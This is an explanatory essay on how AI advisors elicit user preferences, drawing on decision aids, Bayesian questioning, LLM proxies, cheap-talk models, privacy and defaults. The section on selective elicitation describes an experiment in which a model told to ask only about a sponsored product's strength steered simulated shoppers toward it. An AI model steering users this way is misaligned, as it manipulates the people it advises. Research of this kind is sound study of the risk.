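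Economists use the standard gamble to measure how strongly a person prefers one option to another. Ana's values of 100, 70 and 0 for North, East and West meant that she would be as happy with East for certain as with a 70% chance of North and a 30% chance of West. Asking her about this gamble is worth the effort under immediate acceptance, because she faces almost exactly that choice, but under deferred acceptance her answer wouldn't change her list.

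In medicine, the best and worst outcomes in the standard gamble are usually full health and immediate death. If the gardener with the worn-out knee would accept up to a 5% risk of death to cure it, life with her knee scores 0.95. The time trade-off avoids probabilities. If she expects to live another 20 years and would give up two of them to have a healthy knee for the other 18, the score is 18/20, or 0.9. The two methods can give different scores for the same knee. Someone who hates taking risks will refuse almost any gamble with death, so her knee will score close to 1 on the standard gamble even if it makes her miserable.

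### What patient decision aids achieve

Doctors have tested such questions on a large scale through patient decision aids. These are leaflets, videos or websites that explain a medical decision, describe the benefits and harms of each option, and help patients work out what matters most to them, which researchers call values clarification. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) lists 13 ways to do this, from open discussion to the standard gamble. An aid can also clarify values implicitly, by describing the options vividly enough for patients to imagine living with them.

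One explicit example is VOICE, a tool for older adults with advanced cancer. According to *Perceptions of the Values and Outcomes to Improve Cancer Experiences (VOICE) tool*, it covers seven things a patient may care about, including living longer, staying independent, limiting side effects and managing medical costs. In each of seven questions, the patient picks the most and least important item from a small set. This takes up to eight minutes, and the tool then produces a summary with questions to ask her oncologist.

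*Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* (2024) is the latest review of decision aids by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. It covers 209 trials of 107,698 adults facing 71 decisions, with evidence up to March 2022. People who used an aid were 1.75 times as likely as people with usual care to make an informed choice that matched their values. Cochrane has moderate confidence in this result because only 21 of the trials measured it.

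The evidence is stronger for the effects of aids on how people decide. People with an aid scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge and were nearly twice as likely to judge the risks accurately. They also felt clearer about their values and were 28% less likely to leave the decision to the clinician. They had about as much regret as people with usual care. Using an aid during a consultation added only a minute and a half.

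Much of this benefit may come from the information in the aids, since usual care sometimes meant a general leaflet or nothing. Witteman and colleagues included only trials that tested values clarification separately from the rest of the aid. Across 43 methods, explicit exercises reduced the share of choices that conflicted with the patient's values by four percentage points, or one patient in 25. The gain is modest, but an exercise takes only a few minutes.

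In the most effective exercises, the patient rates what matters and the tool calculates how well each option fits. This result is a little hard to interpret because a patient who sees that surgery fits her ratings best may choose it just to be consistent, and researchers will count her choice as matching her values even if her ratings were careless. It would help to know whether patients later had the health outcomes they had said they wanted, but no study measured this, according to NZ Doctor's summary of the Cochrane review.

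Feeling clear about one's values is also different from acting on them. Yılmaz and colleagues asked 282 people who had had other cancers to imagine having an early lung cancer treatable by surgery or precisely targeted radiotherapy, with about the same chance of survival either way. One group only read about the options. A second also ranked six attributes, such as side effects and certainty of success. A third compared 12 pairs of treatments, and software chose each pair so that the person would value the two treatments almost equally.

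The three groups felt about equally clear and equally torn. But people who had compared pairs were more likely than those who had only read the information to prefer the treatment that fitted the attribute most important to them. The researchers added this measure after the study had begun and identified that attribute differently for the two groups, so the finding is tentative. Still, a company that judged its questions only by whether users felt clearer would have seen no benefit from the paired comparisons.

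### Questions that could change the recommendation

A fixed questionnaire asks everyone the same questions, but an adaptive advisor can start with probabilities for what the user might want, update them after every answer, and then choose the next question. Under Bayes' rule, the new probability of each possibility is proportional to its old probability multiplied by the probability that a user who wanted that would give the answer.

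Suppose Fay has two job offers. Job X has better pay, better training and friendlier colleagues, while job Y is close to her parents. The advisor believes that one of these four things matters to Fay far more than the others, and that each is equally likely to be the one. A job is worth 1 to her if it has the thing that matters most and 0 if it doesn't. X has three of the four, so if the advisor asks nothing, it should recommend X, which has an expected value of 0.75.

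The advisor could ask, "Do you care more about what the job itself offers you, or about the people around you?" This separates the pay and training profiles from the colleagues and parents profiles, so it yields one bit of information, the most a two-answer question can give. If Fay says the job itself, X suits her for certain. If she says the people, X and Y are equally likely to suit her, and either has an expected value of 0.5. Her two answers are equally likely, so the average is still (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, and the advisor has learned more about Fay without improving its recommendation.

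Now suppose it asks, "Is living near your parents the most important thing?" There is a one in four chance that she says yes, and then Y is right. If she says no, X is right. The expected value rises to 1, although this question yields less information:

−(¼ log₂ ¼ + ¾ log₂ ¾) ≈ 0.81 bits

| Question | Information | Expected value of the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 0.75 |
| The job itself or the people? | 1 bit | 0.75 |
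| Parents above everything else? | 0.81 bits | 1 |

An advisor should choose questions by how much the answers are expected to improve the decision. To calculate a question's value, take the expected value of the best option after each possible answer, average these values according to how likely each answer is, and subtract the expected value of the best option now. A question has no value if none of its possible answers would change the recommendation, even if they would reveal a lot about the person.

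This also shows when to stop asking. No set of questions could add more than 0.25 to the value of Fay's choice, so the advisor should simply recommend X if the time and trouble of answering them would outweigh that gain. The advisor should also plan more than one question ahead. The first question becomes useful if, when Fay says "the people", the advisor then asks whether she means her colleagues or her parents. This approach also leads to the right job every time, but takes one and a half questions on average.

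Real answers are less reliable. Suppose Fay answers the question about her parents correctly only 90% of the time, whatever the truth is. She then says yes with probability 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 0.3. By Bayes' rule, a yes raises the probability that her parents matter most from 25% to 0.225/0.3, or 75%, which makes Y the better choice. The expected value after the question is 0.9. If she were right only 70% of the time, a yes would raise that probability to just 44%. The advisor should still recommend X, so the question would have wasted her time. A more sophisticated question can therefore be less useful than one that is clearer or easier for her to answer.

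If the chatbot had also asked the gardener whether her bad pain was worse in the morning or the evening, it would have had more information about her but would probably still have recommended the operation. Asking what she most wanted to do again might have led her to mention kneeling.

Some work on LLM questions aims to complete a user's profile rather than improve a decision. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) start with a complete profile of a film viewer and delete one piece at a time, from the most specific to the most general. They then train a model to ask the question that would restore each missing piece. The model learns to ask about genres before directors, which makes the conversation natural. But a model trained this way would ask a question to distinguish between two of Fay's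 profiles even if both point to job X.

Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, compared several rules for choosing questions. Each question in their simulation asked a student which of two sets of five courses was better. Under the most successful rule, the system makes two plausible guesses about what the student values and asks the student to compare the best set under each. The questions therefore concentrate on sets that the student might receive. With this rule, the sets students received were worth 19% more to them than those based on their initial reports alone. The gain was 11% with a rule that maximised information and 10% with random questions. The margins of error are wide, and the simulation's other settings may have favoured the winning rule, but the result fits the lesson of Fay's two jobs.

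### Letting a model answer for the user

In that simulation, an LLM answered the questions as each student's *proxy*, or stand-in. Some business schools, including Wharton and Columbia, assign courses with a system in which students score individual courses and say which pairs go well or badly together. Students make mistakes in these reports, and answering hundreds of extra questions would be tedious. Soumalias and colleagues propose that students instead write one paragraph about what they want, such as a free day and morning labs. The LLM then uses the paragraph to answer about 300 comparison questions.

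The proxy gave the right answer about 72% of the time. That was enough to produce the 19% gain, compared with 14% when students answered 20 questions themselves. The students did better with the proxy in 74% of runs and worse in the rest. When the researchers replaced the LLM with simulated answers that were right only 60% of the time, the gain fell to 4%. At 55% accuracy, students received sets worth 14% less than with no further questions.

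The study's main weakness is that the students were simulated too. Another LLM received each student's exact values and turned them into a paragraph. A real student may not know her values that precisely, or may forget to mention that she can't stand early mornings. Courses also had unlimited seats, so students never had to compete for them.

Rusak and colleagues tested the idea with real people. Their LLM read each participant's description of the tasks they liked and ran a standard gamble on their behalf. It compared each task with a gamble that would give the person either their favourite task or their least favourite, and estimated what probability of getting the favourite would make the two options equally appealing to that person. The resulting rankings matched the participants' own much better than chance, and matched best for people who had put the most effort into ranking.

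Two days later, 704 participants returned and chose between up to three tasks without knowing how each had been selected. One came from a system that used their own rankings, one from a system that used the LLM's estimates, and one from a game in which each person applied for a single task. When many people wanted the same tasks, the LLM's matches became more popular, but the matches based on people's own rankings were still the most popular. According to the paper's abstract, participants preferred the LLM's matches to simpler alternatives under those conditions. Each source of preferences was also paired with a different assignment rule, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference was due to the LLM.

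These proxies had read something the person wrote. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, a discussion paper by Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), tests how well a model can do without such text. Americans read pairs of short life stories and said which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories differed in income, age at death, work, family and other respects. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs, with instructions to answer as an adult American. The main analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people.

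Two people who saw the same pair of lives agreed 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a randomly chosen person about two thirds of the time, so it predicted people's choices better than another person's choice did. A simple explanation is that the model is much more consistent than people and usually picks the more popular life, so the result doesn't show that it knows people better than they know each other. When participants saw the same pair again four weeks later, they chose the same life only 74% of the time. After allowing for this inconsistency, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that the model identifies the majority's preference in 86% to 92% of pairs.

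Even a perfect prediction of what most people prefer would be wrong for many individuals. The researchers estimate that in an average pair of lives, 20% of people truly prefer the less popular one. Giving the model each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children made no meaningful difference, and neither did adding their answers to eight questions about attitudes to money, work, risk and long life. The researchers say they cannot establish the preferences of specific individuals.

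The model also predicted people's choices more reliably than their trade-offs. When GPT-5.4 reasoned before answering, it predicted choices slightly better, but its answers implied a value for a longer life, relative to income, that was more than twice the human figure. Without reasoning, the implied value was within 50% of the human figure. An advisor that used the reasoning version's trade-offs could push a user towards a safer, lower-paid job than she would choose herself.

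Once the user has said what matters to her, a proxy can do much of the repetitive work, such as comparing hundreds of course combinations, placing a new job in an existing ranking, or picking out the few options worth showing her. It can also supply sensible starting probabilities for her preferences before she has said anything. For example, the advisor might learn that most people in Fay's position care more about pay than about living near their parents, and start by assuming that she probably does too.

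But the proxy can't supply the facts that make Fay different from most people. If she wants to live near her parents but most people wouldn't, an advisor that assumes her answer instead of asking will recommend the wrong job. When people differ on a trade-off and her answer could change the recommendation, the advisor should ask her directly. It should also let her correct the proxy's guesses. She should make the final choice herself, especially if it is hard to reverse.

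### When the preference doesn't exist yet

Bayesian questioning assumes that the user already has a preference to discover, which psychologists have long doubted is always true. In experiments with gambles, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that many people chose a gamble with a likely small win over one with an unlikely large win, yet asked for more money to sell the second. Which gamble people favored depended on the question, so it is hard to say which answer showed their true preference.

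Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, build on later work by Baruch Fischhoff and by James Bettman and colleagues, who argued that people construct many preferences along the way, from what they encounter and learn. A first-time buyer of hiking boots can't say what tread depth she wants if she has never heard of it. Asking her more questions won't help. Saracay and colleagues borrow a distinction from economics to describe what would:

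- *Search features* are things she can give a view on as soon as someone asks, such as price or size.
- *Experience features* are things she can judge only after seeing examples, such as the style of a neckline.
- *Credence features* are things she needs an explanation to judge, such as the difference between two similar fabrics.

They tested this with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Nobody stated a preference for all ten straight away. At some point, 44% of participants asked for both kinds of help, and the rest asked for only one. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. Apart from gender, no feature fell into the same category for everyone, so an advisor can't sort its questions once and use the result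 for all users.

The study is small, and any written preference counted as a success. Someone who had just read a paragraph about wool may have felt she ought to have an opinion. Saracay and colleagues didn't test whether participants still held these views later or would have been happier with the sweater.

They then built a benchmark in which AI agents advise simulated shoppers on clothes, films and books. Each shopper has a target item, taken from a real person's purchases or ratings, but at first knows only a few of the preferences that item implies. The agent has up to five turns to talk to the shopper, then searches the catalogue and recommends five items. It succeeds if the shopper picks the target. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received the shopper's full preferences at the start, but 27.6% of the time when it had to find them out through conversation.

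Part of that drop occurs because the agents have to ask about preferences and have few turns to do so, but the kind of feature also matters a lot. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 succeeded 57% of the time when shoppers could answer any question about their preferences, but only 28% when they needed examples or explanations to answer questions about some features. The agents asked plenty of questions and showed examples, but none of the five models tested volunteered explanations of technical features. In a fifth of its questions, GPT-5.2 asked shoppers to confirm something they had already said clearly.

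One smaller model's success rate rose from 36% to 46% when the researchers replaced its descriptions of the examples with complete ones. Giving models the shopper's past ratings made little difference. Newer models may explain more without prompting, so the low scores are more useful for showing what to look for than for judging what today's advisors can do.

The benchmark also simplifies how people form preferences. The target item is fixed from the beginning, so each shopper already has hidden preferences, and a good explanation always reveals the right one. A real student may form a different preference depending on what she hears first. An advisor that explains only the features on which one university does well can create a preference for that university and then satisfy it, and the benchmark can't detect this.

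All of this evidence comes from shopping, so we can't use its percentages to estimate how often an advisor would fail with schools or treatments. But the three kinds of feature seem to apply to these choices too. A student can say at once what fees she can afford. She may need to see two sample timetables, or sit in on a class, before she knows whether she prefers seminars to lectures. And she can't have a view on whether a psychology degree should be accredited until someone explains that she may need accreditation to practise.

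In *When and How to Ask*, Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026) showed 328 people conversations about films at different stages and asked which reply they preferred. Early on, most chose questions about attributes, such as genre. Once the viewer's wishes had become more specific, they increasingly preferred to compare particular films. The same order may also suit other decisions. An advisor could ask a student about subjects and cities first, then show her two real programmes and ask what she likes about each. However, the questions people prefer don't always lead to the best choice, and the study didn't measure whether these did.

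With treatments, explanation probably has to come earlier. In *Shared decision-making with patients with limited health literacy*, an interview study, family doctors named patients' limited understanding of their situation as the main barrier to clarifying values. Examples are also harder to provide, because a patient can't try a knee replacement before choosing it. The gardener could read about several other patients' results, including some who can kneel comfortably and some who can't, but she would still have to imagine her own.

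A preference formed five minutes ago may not last. If there is time, an advisor should ask about the most important trade-off again a few days later, in a different form. It might first ask the gardener how much kneeling matters to her, and later ask her to choose between less pain without kneeling and more pain with it. If her answers conflict, the advisor should show her both and ask what changed, rather than average them and base its recommendation on a view she never held.

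## Giving users no reason to hide what they want

Good questions don't help much if the user doesn't answer them candidly. She may want to look good, keep something private, or avoid giving an employer, school or insurer information it could use against her. Some applicants misreport their preferences to assignment systems for similar reasons, but an applicant who misleads an advisor distorts the advice she gets before she has written her ranked list.

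### How much an answer can credibly convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is about how much one party can credibly tell another when their interests differ. A sender with private information sends a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. Economists call such messages *cheap talk* because they are free to send, bind nobody and can't be checked. Here the user is the sender, and the advisor is the receiver that picks the recommendation.

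Suppose the gardener's insurer runs an advisor that decides how many physiotherapy sessions she gets for her knee, from 0 to 20. Only she knows how many she needs. Put her need on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means 20 sessions and every value is equally likely. The advisor wants to match her need exactly, while she wants a little more, by a gap *b*. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between what she gets and what that side wants:

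Advisor's loss = (sessions − need)²

User's loss = (sessions − need − *b*)²

If *b* is 0.1, she wants two more sessions than the advisor would give her. If the advisor believed every number, someone who needed 10 would therefore say "12". If it subtracted two from every answer, users would add more, and the advisor could no longer learn anything from exact numbers.

A vaguer answer can still be credible. Suppose users can say only "mild" or "serious", and those who need fewer than six sessions (0.3 on the scale) say "mild". The advisor gives each group the average for its range, which is 3 sessions for "mild" and 13 for "serious". A user who needs exactly six sessions wants eight, so she is equally happy with either answer because 3 and 13 are both five away. Users who need fewer than six prefer 3 and those who need more prefer 13, so nobody gains by lying.

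The same reasoning limits how many different messages can be credible. Each recommendation is in the middle of its range, and a user on the border between two ranges wants *b* more than she needs. She is indifferent only if the upper range is 4*b* longer than the lower one. With *N* messages, these extra lengths add up to 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, and they have to fit on a scale of length 1:

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

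With *b* at 0.1, the left side is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so two is the maximum.

| Gap *b* | Extra sessions the user wants | Most messages that can be credible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 1 |

When *b* is 0.25, even a user who needs almost no treatment wants five sessions, so everyone says "serious". The advisor learns nothing from a message that everyone sends, so it gives them all 10 sessions.

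These numbers are upper limits, because users who expect the advisor to ignore their answers have no reason to answer carefully, even when *b* is tiny. At the other extreme, when one side's gain is always the other's loss, talking is no better than babbling, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

This hurts users too. If they could all commit to telling the truth, each would get two sessions fewer than she wanted. When they can only say "mild" or "serious", the typical (root-mean-square) gap between what a user wants and what she gets is about four sessions. But each user still has a reason to exaggerate if the others are honest, so appeals to honesty won't achieve much, and the designer has to make *b* smaller.

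### What changes when the user can ignore the advice

In the model, the receiver's decision is final, but most chatbots only recommend. A gardener who pays for her own physiotherapy can book 12 sessions even if the chatbot recommends 10, so exaggerating gains her nothing and makes the estimate worse. If the advisor has no aims except hers, *b* is zero and she can safely tell it everything.

However, a user can't ignore an option that the advisor never shows her. And if the chatbot passes her answers to her insurer, the insurer makes the decision that matters, and its interests differ from hers even if the chatbot's don't. An advisor with commercial interests raises the opposite problem, because she has to decide how much of what it says to believe.

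Other assumptions are also doubtful. The sender in the model knows exactly what she needs, while many users are still forming their preferences. A school can check a student's exam results but not whether she likes seminars. People may also have reasons to avoid lying itself, as *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* discusses, and someone who hates lying will exaggerate less than the model predicts. On the other hand, the model leaves out shame. Its sender cares only about the recommendation, whereas a real patient may hide her drinking even from an advisor she fully trusts to act in her interest.

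### Presenting oneself to an AI

People change their answers to suit an AI that is judging them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 people, mostly about applying for jobs or college places. In one, 1,138 people described how they approach tasks on two occasions at least four days apart. The first time, they averaged 5.42 on a seven-point scale of analytical thinking if nobody was assessing them, 5.60 if they expected a human assessor and 5.85 if they expected an AI.

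These shifts are small, but they can matter near a cutoff. If an employer accepted only people who scored above 6, 27% of participants would get the job under AI assessment but not under human assessment. That figure probably overstates the effect, because some people's scores would cross the cutoff between any two surveys.

In a later study with real consequences, people ranked eight traits, four analytical and four intuitive, to get into a paid research pool. Those who expected an algorithm to assess them ranked the analytical traits higher, seemingly because they believed AI values analysis over feeling. The effect disappeared when the researchers asked people to think of reasons their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong. When the researchers told people it was a mistake to think algorithms can't process emotions, people presented themselves as slightly less analytical than they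 did to a human. Applicants seem to present themselves as whatever they think the assessor wants.

None of these people were asking for advice, and a woman who wants help finding a suitable job has much less reason to misrepresent herself. But she may not know whether a careers chatbot on an employer's website is advising her or screening her. Goergen and colleagues also surveyed 1,421 real applicants who had played a recruitment company's assessment games. The company hadn't told them who assessed them, but they tended to suspect an algorithm, and those who suspected it more strongly reported adapting their behaviour slightly more. If an advisor doesn't tell users who will read their answers, they have to guess.

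### Managing what the system learns

People also adapt their behaviour to systems designed to please them. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it. The songs were random, and only the instructions differed. People who read that the algorithm mainly used likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who read that it mainly used listening time. People who expected personal recommendations at the end rated an average of 3.6 more songs than those who thought the study was about the public's taste.

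Rating more songs isn't dishonest, but some participants admitted to giving false ratings. One gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they loved punk and wanted more of it. Others avoided pressing "like" on songs they enjoyed because they feared getting only similar ones. Some used private browsing or kept several accounts. About 47% described doing something like this on real platforms, but the figure is rough because ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten separate sessions and its results varied widely.

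These listeners misled the music service because a thumbs-up is a crude message and they expected the algorithm to overreact. The cheap-talk model doesn't explain this, since they and the service wanted much the same thing. A student might likewise keep quiet about a passing interest in nursing, in case every later list she gets is full of nursing degrees. A chatbot can avoid this problem more easily than a music player can, because she can tell it, "I'm curious about nursing, but don't build the list around it." The advisor has to make it clear that she can say this, and then do as she asks.

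Telling people that their behaviour will train an AI can also change what they do. In five studies by Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. Those who knew that their decisions would train an AI decided differently, and the change could become a habit. A user who thinks she is teaching a model how people should choose may not say how she would choose herself.

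### Whether people tell a machine more

A chatbot can't be shocked or gossip with the neighbours, which should make people more candid, but it may keep a permanent record, which should make them more guarded. Researchers have found evidence of both effects.

Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, asked 373 people to imagine a mental-health consultation that ended with a question about whether they ever saw or heard things that others didn't. Average willingness to disclose was 4.78 with a doctor in person, 4.23 with a doctor by text and 3.85 with a chatbot. The gap between the chatbot and the doctor in person was clear, but the gap with the texting doctor could easily be chance. Many people in the texting group also seem to have thought their doctor was a machine, so we can learn little from that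 comparison. The consultation was also imaginary, so nobody had a real symptom to disclose or needed help.

In *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) combined results from many experiments published between 2003 and 2024. They found no significant difference in how much people disclosed to artificial agents and to humans, and their statistical analysis strongly supported there being none. Most of those years came before modern chatbots, though, and an average can hide differences between groups.

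People are more candid with automated interviewers mainly when they fear being judged. American service members reported more mental-health symptoms to a virtual interviewer than in the standard post-deployment assessment, according to *Disclosure is not destigmatization*. In *MimiTalk* (2025), participants were franker with an AI interviewer about academic integrity and unethical uses of AI, but human interviewers drew out richer examples, including specific bad experiences. An AI advisor may therefore learn that a student hates her course without learning about the experience that made her hate it.

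Users of a health-coaching system in *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026) said they told it things they wouldn't normally tell other people, including about a relative's death. They did so partly because it didn't judge them and partly because they could decide what to do next. "I decide what to do with it," one participant said. This fits the theory, since a user who can ignore the advice has less to fear from answering honestly.

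In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most respondents said they were at least as comfortable discussing money, crime and violence with an AI interviewer as with a human. But only six people, all in the second wave of the survey, said they were more comfortable with the AI.

An advisor shouldn't pretend to be human to get people to open up, even though this could work. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which people shared more with a chatbot when they thought it was a person. But the user would be deciding what to reveal based on a lie, and she might never confide in the advisor again once she found out.

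All these studies measure how much people reveal, or say they would reveal, and few can check whether what people reveal is true. They suggest that users won't necessarily be candid with an advisor just because it is a machine. Much depends on what users think will happen to their answers.

### Keeping advice apart from selection

The most direct way to shrink *b* is to give the advising system no part in choosing the person it advises. A university could offer applicants a chatbot that helps them compare courses, but keep its records away from admissions staff. Goergen and colleagues found that people who weren't being assessed described themselves as less analytical than assessed people did, and their descriptions were presumably the most accurate.

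Promising that a human will make the final decision is a weaker fix. Goergen and colleagues told some applicants that an AI would assess them first and a person would then decide. These applicants still presented themselves as more analytical than those who expected only a human assessor, though less so than those who expected only an AI.

Separation may mean that the applicant has to answer the same questions twice, and an advisor that can't see the selection criteria may send her towards jobs she has no chance of getting. The employer can share its criteria with the advisor, as long as the advisor doesn't pass her answers back. If she wants the employer to know, for example, that she can't work nights, the advisor can draft a message for her to send.

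A harder problem is that users can't see whether the two systems are separate. An employer that runs both could break its promise to separate them without anyone noticing. Users will therefore find an independent advisor easier to believe, and an in-house advisor needs outside auditors.

### Limiting what happens to the answers

Even a small chance of a leak can stop someone from telling an advisor what they want. Suppose a woman wants to change jobs because of depression. Telling the advisor this would make its advice worth £200 more to her, but she would lose £10,000 if her employer found out. She should keep quiet if she thinks the chance of her employer finding out is above 2%, so halving the risk from 10% to 5% wouldn't change her decision.

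The advisor should collect sensitive facts only when they could change the recommendation, and it should often ask what the user needs rather than why. For example, it may be enough to ask "Do you need a job with flexible hours?" without asking about a diagnosis. The advisor should use the answers only for the decision the user came with, and ask again before using them for anything else, including training or advertising.

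Strict limits on what an advisor remembers can make it less useful. Ana's advisor could tell her about a free seat at North in August only because it had kept her true ranking. Outsiders who want to check whether an advisor steers its users may also need records of its conversations. A sensible default is to keep what the advisor needs for the current decision until a date the user can see, and let her extend that date. The advisor also shouldn't promise more than its operator can deliver. A court may demand the records, and a new owner may change the policy, but neither can obtain answers that the operator has already deleted.

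### Private sessions when family is present

Sometimes users hide what they want from someone sitting next to them. Zhang Qi consulted the chatbots for his son, who may not want to explain in front of his father why he wants to go to a city at the other end of the country. The gardener's husband may be tired of driving her everywhere, so she may sound keener on surgery when he is in the room.

Interviews suggest that some people value this kind of privacy. A teenager in *Navigating self-injury in a digital world* said of AI, "It's almost easier to open up to, because you know it's not human." Patients with social anxiety in *Patient experience and psychologists' attitudes toward AI in psychological treatment* liked that nobody could see them using an AI assistant. But these people had already chosen to use AI, and the interviews don't show that private conversations lead to better decisions.

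An advisor could discuss facts such as fees and travel with the whole family, then ask the teenager or patient privately what they want. The teenager or patient would then decide what to pass on. Every family should get the private conversation by default, because having to ask for it would suggest that the teenager or patient has something to hide.

Parents have reasonable objections to private sessions. They may be paying, they often know things their child doesn't, and a badly designed advisor could use the session to turn him against their view without their knowing. Some patients also need a relative to interpret or to remember what the doctor said. The private session should add to the family conversation without replacing it, and the advisor should avoid taking sides. The advisor also can't promise complete secrecy. If a teenager might describe self-harm, it has to tell him before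 he starts what it would pass on and to whom. That warning will make some teenagers say less, but breaking a promise of secrecy would be worse. On a phone the whole family shares, the session stays private only if the advisor hides or deletes it afterwards.

### Letting users see and correct the profile

The listeners who feared being pigeonholed had no direct way to correct the algorithm, so they resorted to tricks. An advisor can show the user what it has inferred, which answers led to each inference, and how each inference changed its recommendations. For example, it might tell a student, "You said you study best in quiet places, so I assumed you'd prefer a small city. That removed four universities from your list." The student can reply that she only meant the library. Showing inferences matters most for broad labels, such as the personality types that Alibaba's Qwen assistant assigns,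 because they can affect many recommendations at once.

One objection is that a visible profile teaches people how to game the system. In *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates’ Behavior* (2025), Goergen and colleagues advise companies to be radically transparent about what their AI evaluates. Yet their experiments show that people who learn what an assessor can detect may shift their answers towards it, and they acknowledge that transparency rules could affect this behaviour. This is a serious difficulty for a system that selects people. But a user who games her profile in a system that only advises her mostly gets worse advice, so openness does little harm if advising is kept separate from selection.

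A profile can also influence the person it describes. An 18-year-old who sees "prefers stable careers" may start to believe it, especially if he had no view before. The advisor should phrase each guess as a question and quote his words next to it, so he can judge whether they support it. It should also keep sensitive inferences off the main screen. A boy who has never told his parents that he is gay shouldn't find "wants a city with a gay community" at the top of a plan he is about to read with them.

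## Keeping questions and option lists from steering the user

A user can correct what an advisor has inferred about her, but she is unlikely to notice a question it never asked. An advisor can therefore steer her by leaving questions out, even if everything it says is true and nobody pays it to steer her. A pre-ticked box, the order of a list or a third request to decide can also sway her choice.

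### One honest answer, two different users

*Selective elicitation* means asking about some of the attributes that matter and leaving out others, so that honest answers favour one option. Jiapeng Li's *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) illustrates this with two pairs of headphones. A costs 103 and B costs 114, and both are within budget. Suppose A scores 9 out of 10 for sound and 4 for comfort, B scores 4 for sound and 10 for comfort, and both score 6 for battery life.

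Gita gives sound 68% of the weight, comfort 22% and battery life 10%. Hugo gives comfort 68%, sound 22% and battery life 10%. Li values each product like this:

Value = (weighted average score ÷ 10) − (price − lowest price) ÷ 400

For Gita, A is worth 0.68 × 0.9 + 0.22 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 0.6, or 0.760. B is worth 0.68 × 0.4 + 0.22 × 1.0 + 0.10 × 0.6 − 11/400, or about 0.525.

An assistant now asks each of them whether comfort or battery life matters more. Both truthfully say comfort. A separate program, which sees the products and this answer, recommends B to both.

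| User | Value of A | Value of B | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | 0.760 | 0.525 | B |
| Hugo | 0.530 | 0.801 | B |

B is right for Hugo but gives Gita almost a third less value than she could have had. The two conversations are identical, so nobody reading them could tell which user got the wrong product.

The question fails because the two products have the same battery life. Li measures such failures by how much worse the recommended product could be for the user than the best one, given only what she has said. Here, the assistant knows only that comfort matters to her at least as much as battery life. She might care only about sound, and then B would be 0.53 worse for her than the other product. If the assistant had asked about sound and comfort instead, it could have recommended a product that was at most 0.03 worse than the other, whichever answer she gave.

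Li then tested this with simulated shoppers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol wrote one question for each shopper, and a model that didn't know which product was sponsored then recommended a product. With a neutral instruction, the recommender chose the sponsored product in 40% of the 40 cases, which is also how often that product was the best choice. A second instruction mentioned that the platform would benefit from one product but told GPT-6 Sol to remain helpful. GPT-6 Sol then asked about both of the attributes that mattered in 39 of the 40 cases, and the recommender still chose the sponsored product 40% of the time.

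When a third instruction told the model to ask about the sponsored product's main strength but not its rival's, the share rose to 70%. Of the 40 shoppers, 12 ended up worse off than with the neutral question, by an average of about 0.18, and none ended up better off. Recommendations from a simple statistical program were about as bad as the LLM's, so a cleverer recommender wouldn't have solved the problem. When Li added a second, neutral question wherever the first answer left too much uncertainty, the average loss fell to almost zero.

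The experiment shows that a question alone can steer a choice, but not that today's advisors ask such questions. Li invented the shoppers and their values, and every case had two products, three attributes and one question. The only harmful instruction was for the model to leave something out. The result for the mild instruction is reassuring, but it comes from one model and one wording. An effect on one shopper in 20 could also easily go undetected in 40 similar cases.

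An advisor could also do this by accident. It may ask mostly about attributes it has data on, such as fees, rankings and graduate salaries, and never ask whether a student would rather discuss ideas in a small group. It would then recommend universities with good published figures too often. The gardener with the worn-out knee had the same problem when her chatbot considered pain but not kneeling.

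### Defaults, order and framing

The best field evidence of this kind of steering comes from *advance directives*, the documents that tell doctors what care a person wants if she becomes too ill to say. In *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) gave real directives to 132 patients with incurable chest diseases. All the forms offered the same choices, but one version had care aimed at comfort already marked, another had care aimed at extending life marked, and the third had nothing marked. Patients could cross out a marked option and choose another.

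Among those who returned a completed form, 77% chose comfort when the form had it marked in advance, 61% when nothing was marked and 43% when life extension was marked. If we assume that marking an option never puts anyone off it, then 43% would have chosen comfort on every form and 23% on none. For the remaining 34%, the choice depended on which form they got.

That figure is rough because it comes from only 94 forms. In a larger trial by the same research programme, *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020), the gap between the two marked versions was 26 percentage points across 264 valid forms. Cancer patients in China also followed the defaults in *Structuring healthcare advance directives*, where 66% chose life-extending care when the form had marked it, compared with 37% on a similar form without the mark.

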